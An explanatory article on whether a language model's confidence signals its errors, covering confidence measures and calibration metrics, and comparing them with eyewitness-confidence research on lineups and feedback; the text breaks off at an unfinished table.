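# When a language model's own confidence can signal that it is wrong

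## What a model's confidence is and how it is tested

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, so a reader who does not already know the truth has little way to tell them apart. The model's confidence may help. Confidence here means any quantity the model produces that people can read as the chance that its answer is correct, whether a probability inside the program or a written statement such as "90% sure". If confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, people can use it to decide which answers to check. Psychologists have studied the same problem in eyewitnesses, whose first statement of confidence is often informative, while later statements, made after feedback, are not.

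To test a model's confidence, a researcher must choose which quantity to measure and what standard it should meet. Published results depend heavily on both choices, which explain some apparent disagreements about whether models "know" when they are wrong.

### How a model assigns probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a model gives "Sinclair" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Lewis" a probability of 0.8 as the second, the answer "Sinclair Lewis" has a probability of 0.72.

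These probabilities come from two stages of training. In the first, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. On average, this penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. For example, if one word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, the best probability for it is 0.7. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant.

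Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, using the same penalty as the first stage. Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers with a reward function and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that preference training and reinforcement learning no longer train the model to match any frequency in data. A model can raise its reward by moving nearly all its probability onto one answer, even if that answer is only slightly better than the next. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in six models that post-training tends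 to make confidence match accuracy less closely.

### Five signals from one question

Xie and colleagues illustrate their method with the trivia question "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" The answer is Sinclair Lewis, but the novelist Upton Sinclair is a tempting wrong answer. Suppose a model answers "Sinclair Lewis". Researchers have at least five ways to measure its confidence in that answer. The values below are illustrative.

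| Signal | How to obtain it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens: 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probability of "Yes" (0.63) with that of "No" (0.07): 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Sampling agreement | Ask the question ten more times; seven of the ten answers name Sinclair Lewis | 0.70 |
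| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage; the model writes "95%" | 0.95 |
| Readout of internal activity | Apply a formula, fitted on other questions, to the numbers inside the model | 0.77 |

The answer probability requires no extra computation, but it depends on the wording as well as the fact. "Sinclair Lewis" gets 0.72, and some of the remaining 0.28 belongs to "Lewis" or "It was Sinclair Lewis", which are also correct. Long answers also get low probabilities simply because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is the square root of 0.72, or 0.85. When the possible answers form a short fixed list, Xie and colleagues instead divide the answer's probability by the total for the list. If the list contains only Sinclair Lewis at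 0.72 and Upton Sinclair at 0.18, the result for Sinclair Lewis is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80.

P(True) turns any question into a yes-or-no question about an existing answer, so the many ways of wording an answer no longer matter. The model has to generate one more token. Like the answer probability, P(True) requires access to the model's output probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

Sampling agreement needs only the answers and a rule for deciding when two of them match. Studies apply it quite differently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) drew three extra answers per question, while *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of questions about financial documents, drew eight and counted an answer as confident only if all eight agreed.

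Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the easiest signal to get from a commercial model because the model writes it as text, like the answer. Some researchers ask for a percentage, and others offer a verbal scale. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven steps from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The numbers tend to be coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites work in which more than 78% of responses on a 0-to-100 scale fell on three round numbers.

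The last signal comes from the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer before it produces its next token. Researchers record these numbers for questions whose answers they can check, then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts whether the model is right. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used three models and seven datasets to compare how well probes and the other methods estimate a model's performance on a given question. The probe was generally the best for two of the models, while stated confidence was the best for gpt-oss-20b.

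The five signals can disagree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes assistant models of 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the same models still distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance.

### Calibration and discrimination

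A confidence signal can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if its values match the share of answers that are right, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. It discriminates well if right answers get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists, warn that researchers often conflate the two when they interpret data on human confidence. They illustrate calibration with a weather forecaster whose predictions of rain average 60% over a period in which it rains on 60% of the days, though such a forecaster may still be unable to tell which days will be wet.

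The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, and a perfect score is zero. Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers.

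The Brier score skips the bins. It takes the confidence c in each answer, subtracts the outcome z (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares the difference and averages:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − z)²

Lower is again better.

Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In spite of the name, its meaning is simple. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

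AUROC = P(right higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random confidence scores would give on average. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. The curve in the name comes from moving a cut-off along the confidence scale and plotting, at each position, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it.

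Two imaginary models show that a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence to every answer. Model B gives 99% to each of its right answers and 95% to each of its wrong ones.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins of equal width | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.271 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

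Model A's 100 answers all fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70, so its ECE is zero. Model B's answers all fall in the top bin, between 0.9 and 1. Their average confidence is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.978, and their accuracy is 0.70, so Model B's ECE is 0.278. The AUROC compares the confidence of each of the 70 right answers with that of each of the 30 wrong ones, 2,100 pairs in all. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, while Model A gives both answers the same confidence.

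Model A scores better on both ECE and the Brier score, but only Model B's confidence can signal its errors. Someone who has seen Model B's record can set a threshold at 97% and catch all 30 mistakes, while no threshold helps with Model A. However, someone who hasn't seen that record will trust a wrong answer that Model B gives with 95% confidence.

An old decomposition of the Brier score, which Fleming and Lau set out for psychologists, explains the result. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration penalty, minus resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence values. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, for both models. Model A has no calibration penalty and no resolution, so its score is 0.21. Model B has the highest possible resolution, 0.21, but its confidence is far too high on wrong answers, which adds a penalty of 0.271 and makes its score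 0.271. A researcher with some marked answers can correct Model B's confidence by learning a new scale that maps 95% to something near 0 and 99% to something near 1. Isotonic regression, which *On Calibration of Large Language Models* applied to stated confidence and P(True), fits such a scale without ever reversing the order of the values. Rescaling cannot improve Model A's score, because its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

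The same split appears in real models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated probability with a linear probe on its internal activity, using 3,020 outputs. The two signals ranked answers about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.758 for the stated probability and 0.756 for the probe. Only the probe's probabilities came close to the observed frequencies, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probabilities, which were too high when above 0.5. On questions from a news source outside the original data, the stated probability's AUROC fell to 0.587, so good ranking in one domain does not guarantee it in another.

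ECE and the Brier score are also hard to compare between models, because both depend on accuracy. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model with accuracy a that gives the same confidence q to every answer. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Two models that give every answer 90% confidence behave identically in their confidence, but if one gets 60% of its answers right and the other 85%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.05 and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.13. One remedy Yang and colleagues propose is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. After such corrections, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse.

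AUROC also depends somewhat on accuracy. Fleming and Lau give the extreme example of a person who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task. The correct answers are luck, so the person's confidence can't distinguish them from the errors better than chance. People generally appear better at judging their own answers on easy tasks than on hard ones. The link is looser among language models. Cacioli tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, using length-corrected answer probability as the confidence signal. The most accurate model, Gemma-2 (63% right), had the lowest AUROC, 0.760, and the least accurate, the base version of Llama-3 (48%), had the highest, 0.847. On a second set of questions, accuracy had no rank correlation with Cacioli's main measure, the amount of information that confidence carries about correctness.

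Small details of procedure can matter as much as the choice of model. An answer's probability depends on the text before it, and Kim and Kang measured how much by changing only that text while keeping the same answers, stated confidences and correctness labels. Averaged over five models and four datasets, the AUROC of the answer probability was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both cases. A researcher would therefore find stated confidence to be the better signal when using the bare question, but the worse one when using the original prompt, even though the answers were the same.

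Grading errors can also make a model look overconfident, because a program may reject a correct answer that the model was sure of. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer their program had marked wrong on 100 trivia questions, one model's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. Cacioli had to revise published results, including the ranking of the models, after finding that the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Most of these errors occurred because the grader failed to recognize correct answers inside longer sentences.

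Meyer and colleagues' study also shows that evidence can be thin for models that rarely err. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for three-sample agreement. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight. Each DeepSeek Flash error therefore accounts for about a ninth of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers used to calculate that model's AUROC.

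### How often low-confidence answers are wrong

A person who sees a low confidence value wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong, which none of these measures shows directly. An estimate is the share of wrong answers among those with confidence below some cut-off. For Model B, all 30 answers below a cut-off of 97% are wrong. At a cut-off of 100%, every answer counts as low-confidence, so the share drops to 30%, the model's overall error rate. For Model A, the share is 30% at any cut-off with any answers below it.

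Overall accuracy enters as well. Let a be the model's accuracy, k the share of its wrong answers that fall below the cut-off, and f the share of its right answers that do. Then

share wrong = (1 − a)k / ((1 − a)k + af)

If a confidence signal puts 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right answers below a cut-off, the share of low-confidence answers that are wrong depends on the model's accuracy. That share is 90% when the model is right 40% of the time, 72% when it is right 70% of the time, and 24% when it is right 95% of the time. In the last case, most low-confidence answers are correct. The AUROC is the same in all three cases because it depends only on how confidence is distributed within the right answers and within the wrong ones.

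Rearranging the formula shows that low confidence means "probably wrong" only when k / f exceeds a / (1 − a). At 70% accuracy, wrong answers must be 2.3 times as likely as right ones to fall below the cut-off, and at 95% accuracy they must be 19 times as likely. As accuracy rises, a confidence signal that is useful for choosing which answers to check may therefore never justify rejecting them. For example, if 24% of the low-confidence answers from a model with 95% accuracy are wrong, most of them are right, but they are still nearly five times as likely to be wrong as the model's average answer.

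*Confidently Wrong* gives enough data to calculate how often two real models' low-confidence answers were wrong, if confidence counts as low whenever eight repeated answers don't all agree. Qwen3-8B got 69.9% of its answers right and was unanimous on 82%, and 19% of all its answers were unanimous and wrong. By subtraction, about 11 of every 18 low-confidence answers were wrong, or 62%. Llama-3.1-8B got 60.1% right and was unanimous on only 36%, with 5% unanimous and wrong, so about 35 of every 64 low-confidence answers were wrong, or 55%. Low confidence was therefore a slightly stronger sign of error for Qwen, even though Qwen made fewer errors overall. But it was also rarer for Qwen and missed most of its errors. Of Qwen's 30 errors per hundred answers, 19 were unanimous, compared with 5 of Llama's 40.

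The share of answers flagged as wrong that really are wrong varies widely between datasets. With Llama-3-8B's answer probabilities as the signal, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) reports 27% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 86% on a set of commonsense questions. Differences in either the model's error rate or the quality of the signal would produce such a spread, so the figures are hard to interpret without the error rates.

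A stricter confidence cut-off accepts fewer wrong answers but leaves more tasks unanswered. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups the programs a model writes for one task by what they do. In its tests, wrong answers outnumbered right ones below a confidence of 0.34. A cut-off strict enough to hold the error rate of accepted programs to 2% left 36.8% of the tasks with an answer, and the cut-off with no observed errors left 15.6%.

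### A simple model of evidence

Psychologists have a simple account of why confidence should be related to error in choices between two options. Suppose a person has to say which of two countries has more people. Memory provides evidence, which is positive if it favours the first country and negative if it favours the second. The evidence is noisy, so the same question might produce a slightly different value on another day. The person picks the first country if the value is above zero and the second if it is below. Zero is the decision boundary, and confidence grows with the distance from it. *Modality independent or modality specific?*, a study of visual and auditory judgements, describes a family of models built on this assumption.

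The arithmetic is easy to follow in a small case. Let the true evidence be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the noise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the evidence value on some trial is x, the probability that the choice is correct works out as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

Confidence is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.88 one unit away, and 0.98 two units away. When the truth is +1, noise pushes the value below zero about 16% of the time, causing an error. Only large noise can push the value past the boundary, and noise large enough to push it far past is rarer still. The average error is therefore 0.53 units from the boundary, compared with 1.29 units for the average correct choice, so errors tend to have low confidence.

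An easier question makes the difference larger. With true evidence of +2, only about 2% of choices are wrong, and these lie on average 0.37 units from the boundary, against 2.06 for correct choices. As questions get easier, confidence in right answers should therefore rise and confidence in wrong answers should fall. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, prove this without assuming a bell curve. They define confidence as the probability of being correct given the internal evidence and the choice. This definition implies that accuracy at each level of confidence equals that confidence, and that confidence can help predict accuracy even among questions of equal difficulty. The pattern of rising and falling confidence also requires that the rule for turning evidence into confidence stay the same for easy and hard questions, and that the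 spread of the evidence shift steadily as questions get easier.

People's confidence fits the account reasonably well. In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs had five trained listeners judge which ear was receiving faster clicks, over 22,427 trials. They also gave the country task to 27 untrained people. In both experiments, as the questions got easier, confidence rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. The country task matters more for a comparison with language models, because it draws on general knowledge and the participants got no feedback.

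The fall in confidence in wrong answers as questions get easier is less secure than the tendency of errors to lie near the boundary. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, show that this fall is a special case that arises when the person cannot tell how hard the question is. When the person has good separate evidence about difficulty, confidence rises as questions get easier, for right and wrong answers alike. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* tested GPT-4 for the pattern on 60 questions, each asked with two options, with four options and with none. The gap between confidence in right and in wrong answers was smaller than in people and changed with the format. The human results did not fully fit the pattern either, since people's confidence in their wrong answers rose on the easiest quarter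 of the questions.

In a language model, the closest counterpart to the evidence is the margin between its top two answers. If Sinclair Lewis has a probability of 0.72 and Upton Sinclair 0.18, it would take a large disturbance to reverse their order, but at 0.46 and 0.44, rewording the question might be enough. This account assumes, however, that errors come from noise around evidence that points to the right answer. If a model has learned a falsehood, its evidence points firmly to the wrong answer, far from the boundary, and its confidence will be high. Meyer and colleagues found several such cases. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight were unchanged in all three repeated answers, including a wrong name for a boxer and a wrong origin for the ambulance.

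## What eyewitness research found about first and later confidence

A witness to a crime may pick out a photograph at a police station and say how sure they are, then identify the defendant in court months later and again say how sure they are. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how well such statements match whether the identification was correct, because mistaken identifications send innocent people to prison. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and eyewitnesses had identified the wrong person in more than 70% of those cases.

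Researchers broadly agree that a witness's confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy, but they disagree about how far to trust the witness's first statement of confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this first statement is highly informative if police test the witness's memory properly, and that juries should ignore every later one. The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable or Is It* (2015) reports that, before they wrote together, the two psychologists already agreed that juries should ignore later statements if police had recorded the first one and run the lineup fairly.

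### Why confidence once seemed uninformative

The older view rested on correlation coefficients. Researchers showed participants a staged crime and then a lineup, asked for a decision and a confidence rating, and correlated the ratings with accuracy, scored 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. In the 1970s the correlations generally fell between 0 and 0.20. In 1995 Siegfried Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 for witnesses who had picked someone, a respectable effect by the usual standards. Other psychologists still cited their paper as evidence of a weak relation, and courts came to share that view. New Jersey's instructions told jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". The supreme courts of Georgia and Utah told trial judges not to instruct jurors to weigh a witness's certainty.

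A low correlation can hide a strong relation, as Peter Juslin and colleagues showed in 1996. If witnesses are perfectly calibrated, the correlation works out as

correlation = standard deviation of confidence / standard deviation of outcomes

where the outcomes are the 1s and 0s. If half the witnesses are 60% sure and half are 80% sure, the two standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.46, and the correlation is only 0.22. If half are 10% sure and half are 90% sure, the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.50, and the correlation is 0.80. Confidence matches accuracy equally well in both groups, but the second group uses more of the scale.

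In a 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Wells, participants tried to identify two people from a video. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.32 for one person and 0.36 for the other. But among participants who picked someone, those who were 90 to 100% confident were right 84.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for those who were 0 to 20% confident.

Even these percentages do not answer a jury's question. A police lineup normally contains one suspect, who may or may not be the culprit, and several fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler has made a mistake, but the police know that at once and do not prosecute the filler. Juries meet only witnesses who picked the suspect. Wixted and Wells therefore use a measure that leaves the fillers out:

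accuracy of suspect identifications = G / (G + I)

Here G is the number of times witnesses picked a guilty suspect, and I is the number of times they picked an innocent one. In most experiments, no one in the culprit-absent lineups is designated as the innocent suspect, so researchers estimate I by dividing the total number of picks from those lineups by the number of people in each lineup.

Counting only identifications of the suspect, rather than every choice, gives a much higher accuracy. If witnesses make 100 highly confident choices, 80 of the culprit and 20 of someone in a six-person lineup without the culprit, 80% of all their choices are right. But only about a sixth of the 20 errors, or 3.3, would fall on the innocent suspect, so the accuracy of suspect identifications is 80 / 83.3, or 96%. For 100 hesitant choices, 25 right and 75 wrong, accuracy rises from 25% to 67%, because most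 of the errors fall on fillers and are not counted. High accuracy on this measure therefore depends partly on the lineup and not only on the witness's memory.

### Five conditions for a proper test

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to identifications made under what they call pristine conditions. Wells and five colleagues had recommended the same procedures in 1998:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect. If everyone in it is a suspect, a witness who guesses will always incriminate somebody.
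2. The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
3. The police warn the witness that the offender may not be in the lineup, so the witness does not feel obliged to choose.
4. The officer who runs the lineup does not know which person is the suspect.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

Choosing suitable fillers can be difficult. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. The police had begun to suspect McAlister because he resembled a sketch that the victim had helped to make, so the likeness was not pure coincidence. When a sketch leads the police to a suspect, he will stand out among fillers who fit only the witness's verbal description. Wixted and Wells say that the police should therefore choose fillers who also resemble the sketch.

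The fourth condition guards against unintended influence. In a 2001 experiment by Lynn Garrioch and Elizabeth Brimacombe, some of the people running a lineup expected the culprit to be in a particular position, though the culprit was never there. Witnesses who picked the expected person reported much more confidence than witnesses whose administrator had no expectation. The administrators had been told not to depart from their script. All of them believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

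Many real identifications do not meet these conditions. As recently as 2001, no American jurisdiction used blind administrators. By 2017, eight states had passed laws requiring them, and others had introduced them in other ways. Wixted and Mickes (2025) still concede in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* that pristine conditions do not apply to most real cases. Brown, Newirth and Scheck called it "dangerously misguided" to suggest that courts could simply tell jurors to use first confidence, with no change in police procedure. They argued that without reform, nothing ensures that the police preserve a meaningful first statement, and jurors may be unable to disregard a confident witness in front of them.

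A witness's memory may also change before the first lineup. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, imagine a shop clerk who sees an arrested man's photograph in a newspaper, decides that he is the attacker and then confidently picks him from a lineup. What the police call the first identification is in effect the second, and a well-run lineup cannot undo that kind of contamination. In 321 of 703 exonerations that involved mistaken witnesses, an eyewitness's memory had first made the innocent person a suspect, for example through a description or a chance sighting in the street.

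### What the reanalysis found

Wixted and Wells recalculated accuracy for experiments designed to meet their conditions. They began with three of the 30 experiments from the 1995 analysis, the only ones whose data they could still get. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy in these was 0.37. Suspect identifications made with the lowest confidence were right 61.4% of the time, and those made with the highest confidence were right 97.0% of the time.

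The results were nearly the same in a larger set of 15 studies, all using a 100-point scale. Identifications with 0 to 20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time on average, and those with 90 to 100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time. High-confidence accuracy varied little between studies, from 94.2% to 99.7%, while low-confidence accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%. All of these figures describe adults who picked someone from the lineup. Confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy when a witness says the culprit is not there.

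A figure of 63.7% may seem high for identifications that Wixted and Wells call error-prone. But about half the lineups in most of these experiments contained the culprit, so random choices would have been right 50% of the time. In police work the proportion may be lower. If p is the share of lineups that contain the culprit, and witnesses otherwise behave as they do in the experiments, then

odds of guilt = odds in the experiments × p / (1 − p)

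With p at 35%, the accuracy of high-confidence identifications falls from 97.1% to about 95%, and the accuracy of low-confidence identifications falls from 63.7% to about 49%. The police can raise p by requiring some evidence before they put a person in a lineup, but more than a third of American investigators in one national survey thought they needed no evidence.

The 35% comes from a study of 348 lineups run by the robbery division of the Houston Police Department in 2013. In police data nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty, but accuracy can be estimated from how often witnesses chose fillers. Houston witnesses made 72 high-confidence identifications of suspects and 17 of fillers. Each lineup had five fillers, so if witnesses choose an innocent suspect no more often than any one filler, about 17 / 5, or three, of the 72 suspects were innocent, which makes accuracy about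 96%. A formal model of the same data estimated accuracy at about 97% for high-confidence identifications and close to 50% for low-confidence ones. A smaller study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, had a similar result. Witnesses there made 26 rapid and completely certain identifications from lineups of strangers, and 25 were of the suspect, where guessing would have produced about four.

The Houston estimate depends on the lineups being fair. Several critics suspect they were not, since an innocent person may be put in a lineup because they resemble the offender. Wixted and Mickes tested this by fitting a model that allowed innocent suspects to match witnesses' memories better than fillers did, but this did not improve the fit. They also checked the method on a laboratory study of 6,230 people, in which the researchers knew who was guilty. Without using that information, they estimated from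 the model that 45% of lineups in one format and 60% in the other contained the culprit. The true shares were 50% and 61%. High-confidence accuracy in the laboratory study was about 97%, the same as in Houston. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, though researchers can use a statistical model to test only indirectly whether they held in Houston.

### Does a poor view make confident witnesses wrong?

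The police can control the lineup, but not how long, from what distance or in what light the witness saw the offender. Wixted and Wells treated the effect of these conditions on confident identifications as an open question. Carolyn Semmler and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people know when they have had a poor view and require a closer match to memory before they claim to be sure. If so, a poor view should reduce the number of confident identifications more than it reduces their accuracy.

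The laboratory study that Wixted and Mickes used for comparison largely fits this prediction. Participants saw a culprit at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. At 10 feet, 33% of them made a high-confidence suspect identification, more than 400 in all. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, 33 in all. Accuracy stayed very high at the shorter distances and fell to 89% at 210 feet. As viewing got worse, participants became more willing to pick someone with low confidence but required a stronger match before claiming high confidence.

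Some results are less favourable. In an experiment by Robert Lockamyeir and colleagues, high-confidence accuracy was about 97% at 3 metres but only 63% at 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes reply that the 63% figure is based on just 19 suspect identifications, so a few careless participants could have distorted it. But at 63% accuracy, about seven of the 19 were identifications of innocent suspects. That number is an estimate, calculated by dividing the confident choices from culprit-absent lineups by six, so the seven represent about 42 actual mistakes, which is too many to blame on a few people.

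Researchers disagree about the Houston data because they count different choices. Anne Giacona and colleagues found that witnesses' high-confidence choices were of the suspect 87% of the time after a good view, but only 71% after a poor one. They concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes found almost the same percentages, 88% and 73%, when they grouped the laboratory distances into good and poor views. But most of the extra errors were choices of fillers, and suspect identifications were 98% accurate after a good view and 96% accurate after a poor one. In that experiment, the culprit was present in roughly half of the lineups or slightly more. If the culprit is present in only 35%, accuracy falls to about 96% and 93%, so a poor view nearly doubles the risk of error, from about 4% to about 7%. Both sides have a point, since most confident identifications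 after a poor view are still right, but the added risk matters in a criminal trial.

Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, showed 1,055 children and adults a theft in virtual reality to test the effect of a brief view. The thieves were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. High-confidence suspect identifications were right 52% of the time after the short view and about 58% after the long one, little better than chance in either case. The experiment cannot show that the brief view caused the low accuracy, because participants remembered the thieves poorly in both conditions and the length of the view had no clear effect on their performance. Nearly all the highly confident participants were children. None of the 213 adults correctly identified a thief at the highest level of confidence, so there was no adult accuracy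 rate to compare. An earlier experiment by Matthew Palmer and colleagues did compare adults who saw a person for 5 or 90 seconds, and the highly confident ones were very accurate after either.

The results for children are a more serious problem for the theory. Children aged 5 to 8 were barely better than chance even at the highest confidence. Those aged 9 to 13 were right about 70% of the time, based on only six correct identifications. In an earlier study with better viewing conditions, accuracy at the highest confidence was 87% for the youngest children and 97% for the oldest. Semmler's theory requires people to know how good their memory is, and young children often don't. Some adults may not know either. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who are poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

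### Why low confidence is the more dependable warning

A witness's high confidence is trustworthy only when the identification procedure is good. Researchers have tested this mostly with unfair lineups, in which the suspect stands out. In one experiment, identifications made with the highest confidence on a seven-point scale were correct 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with unfair ones. In another, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 86% when everyone in the lineup had the feature or that part of everyone's face was covered, and about 66% when only the suspect had it. High-confidence accuracy also falls to around 80% in what American police call a showup, where the witness sees a single person instead of a lineup.

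According to Wixted and Wells, low confidence signals a high risk of error whether the procedure was good or bad. If hesitant identifications are often wrong even in a fair test, a biased test gives no reason to trust them more. So if the witness was unsure from the start, a defence lawyer can challenge the identification without proving that the police ran a bad lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues, who reject much of what Wixted has said about confident witnesses, accept that low initial confidence may be a warning sign.

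Signal detection theory, a standard account of memory decisions, explains both halves of this asymmetry. It resembles the simple model of noisy evidence, where the evidence is how well a face matches the witness's memory. In an example from Wixted and Wells, 37% of guilty faces but only 2% of innocent ones match strongly enough for high confidence. If guilty and innocent faces are equally common, high-confidence identifications are therefore right about 95% of the time. For low confidence, the figures are 13% and 9%, so identifications are right about 59% of the time. If something makes every face seem more familiar, such as an earlier look at the suspect's photograph, and the witness does not allow for it, many more innocent faces match strongly enough for high confidence, and the accuracy of high-confidence identifications falls sharply.

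In a commentary on Wixted and Wells's paper, Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund pointed out that confidence can still indicate accuracy when conditions are not pristine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. After a bad procedure, a more confident witness may still be more likely to be right than a less confident one, but we can no longer assume that a very confident witness is almost certainly right.

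The evidence for the asymmetry is uneven. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that researchers had closely studied high-confidence accuracy only for unfair lineups, not for violations of the other four conditions. Their examples also concern influences that raise confidence. An influence that lowered confidence could leave many correct identifications with low confidence ratings, which would make low confidence a less reliable sign of error. A recent experiment on feedback makes it possible to check whether this happens.

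### How feedback changes confidence

Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton is the best-known case of confidence that grew after the first test. Thompson had been raped, and the police showed her a set of photographs in which every man was a suspect. She hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that seemed to confirm her choice, and later showed her a live lineup in which Cotton was the only suspect. By the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The attacker, Bobby Poole, was in neither the photographs nor the live lineup. By 2000 Thompson had forgotten her initial doubt, and she wrote of the first identification, "I was completely confident. I was sure."

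Wells and Amy Bradfield studied this effect in a 1998 experiment that became a model for later work. Some witnesses who have made a mistaken identification hear a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect", while others hear no such remark. The researcher then asks them all how confident they were when they made the identification. The remark came after the identification, so any difference between the groups must come from a change in how they remember or report their confidence. Witnesses who hear the remark report having been much more confident. Most say that it did not influence them, but Wells and Bradfield found that these witnesses were influenced just as much as those who said it did. Feedback also changes what witnesses say about how good their view was and how closely they paid attention.

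A 2014 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay, Wells and Amy Douglass found that praise after a mistaken identification raises a witness's confidence by about one standard deviation on average. Praise raises confidence less when the identification is correct, so it narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong witnesses. A court therefore cannot make up for a missing record of a witness's initial confidence by asking the witness to think back to the lineup.

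Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, report enough data to show how feedback affects confidence in right and wrong identifications separately. They showed 1,565 people a video of an assault by four men and then four lineups, two of which contained one of the attackers. After each decision, and before rating their confidence, participants read either that they had done very well and agreed with most people, or that most people had answered differently. The researchers assigned these messages at random, so the messages carried no information about accuracy. The table counts ratings above 70% as high confidence and ratings of 30% or less as low. The percentages are calculated from the frequencies that Bell and colleagues report.

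| | After a message of doubt | After praise |
|---|---|---|
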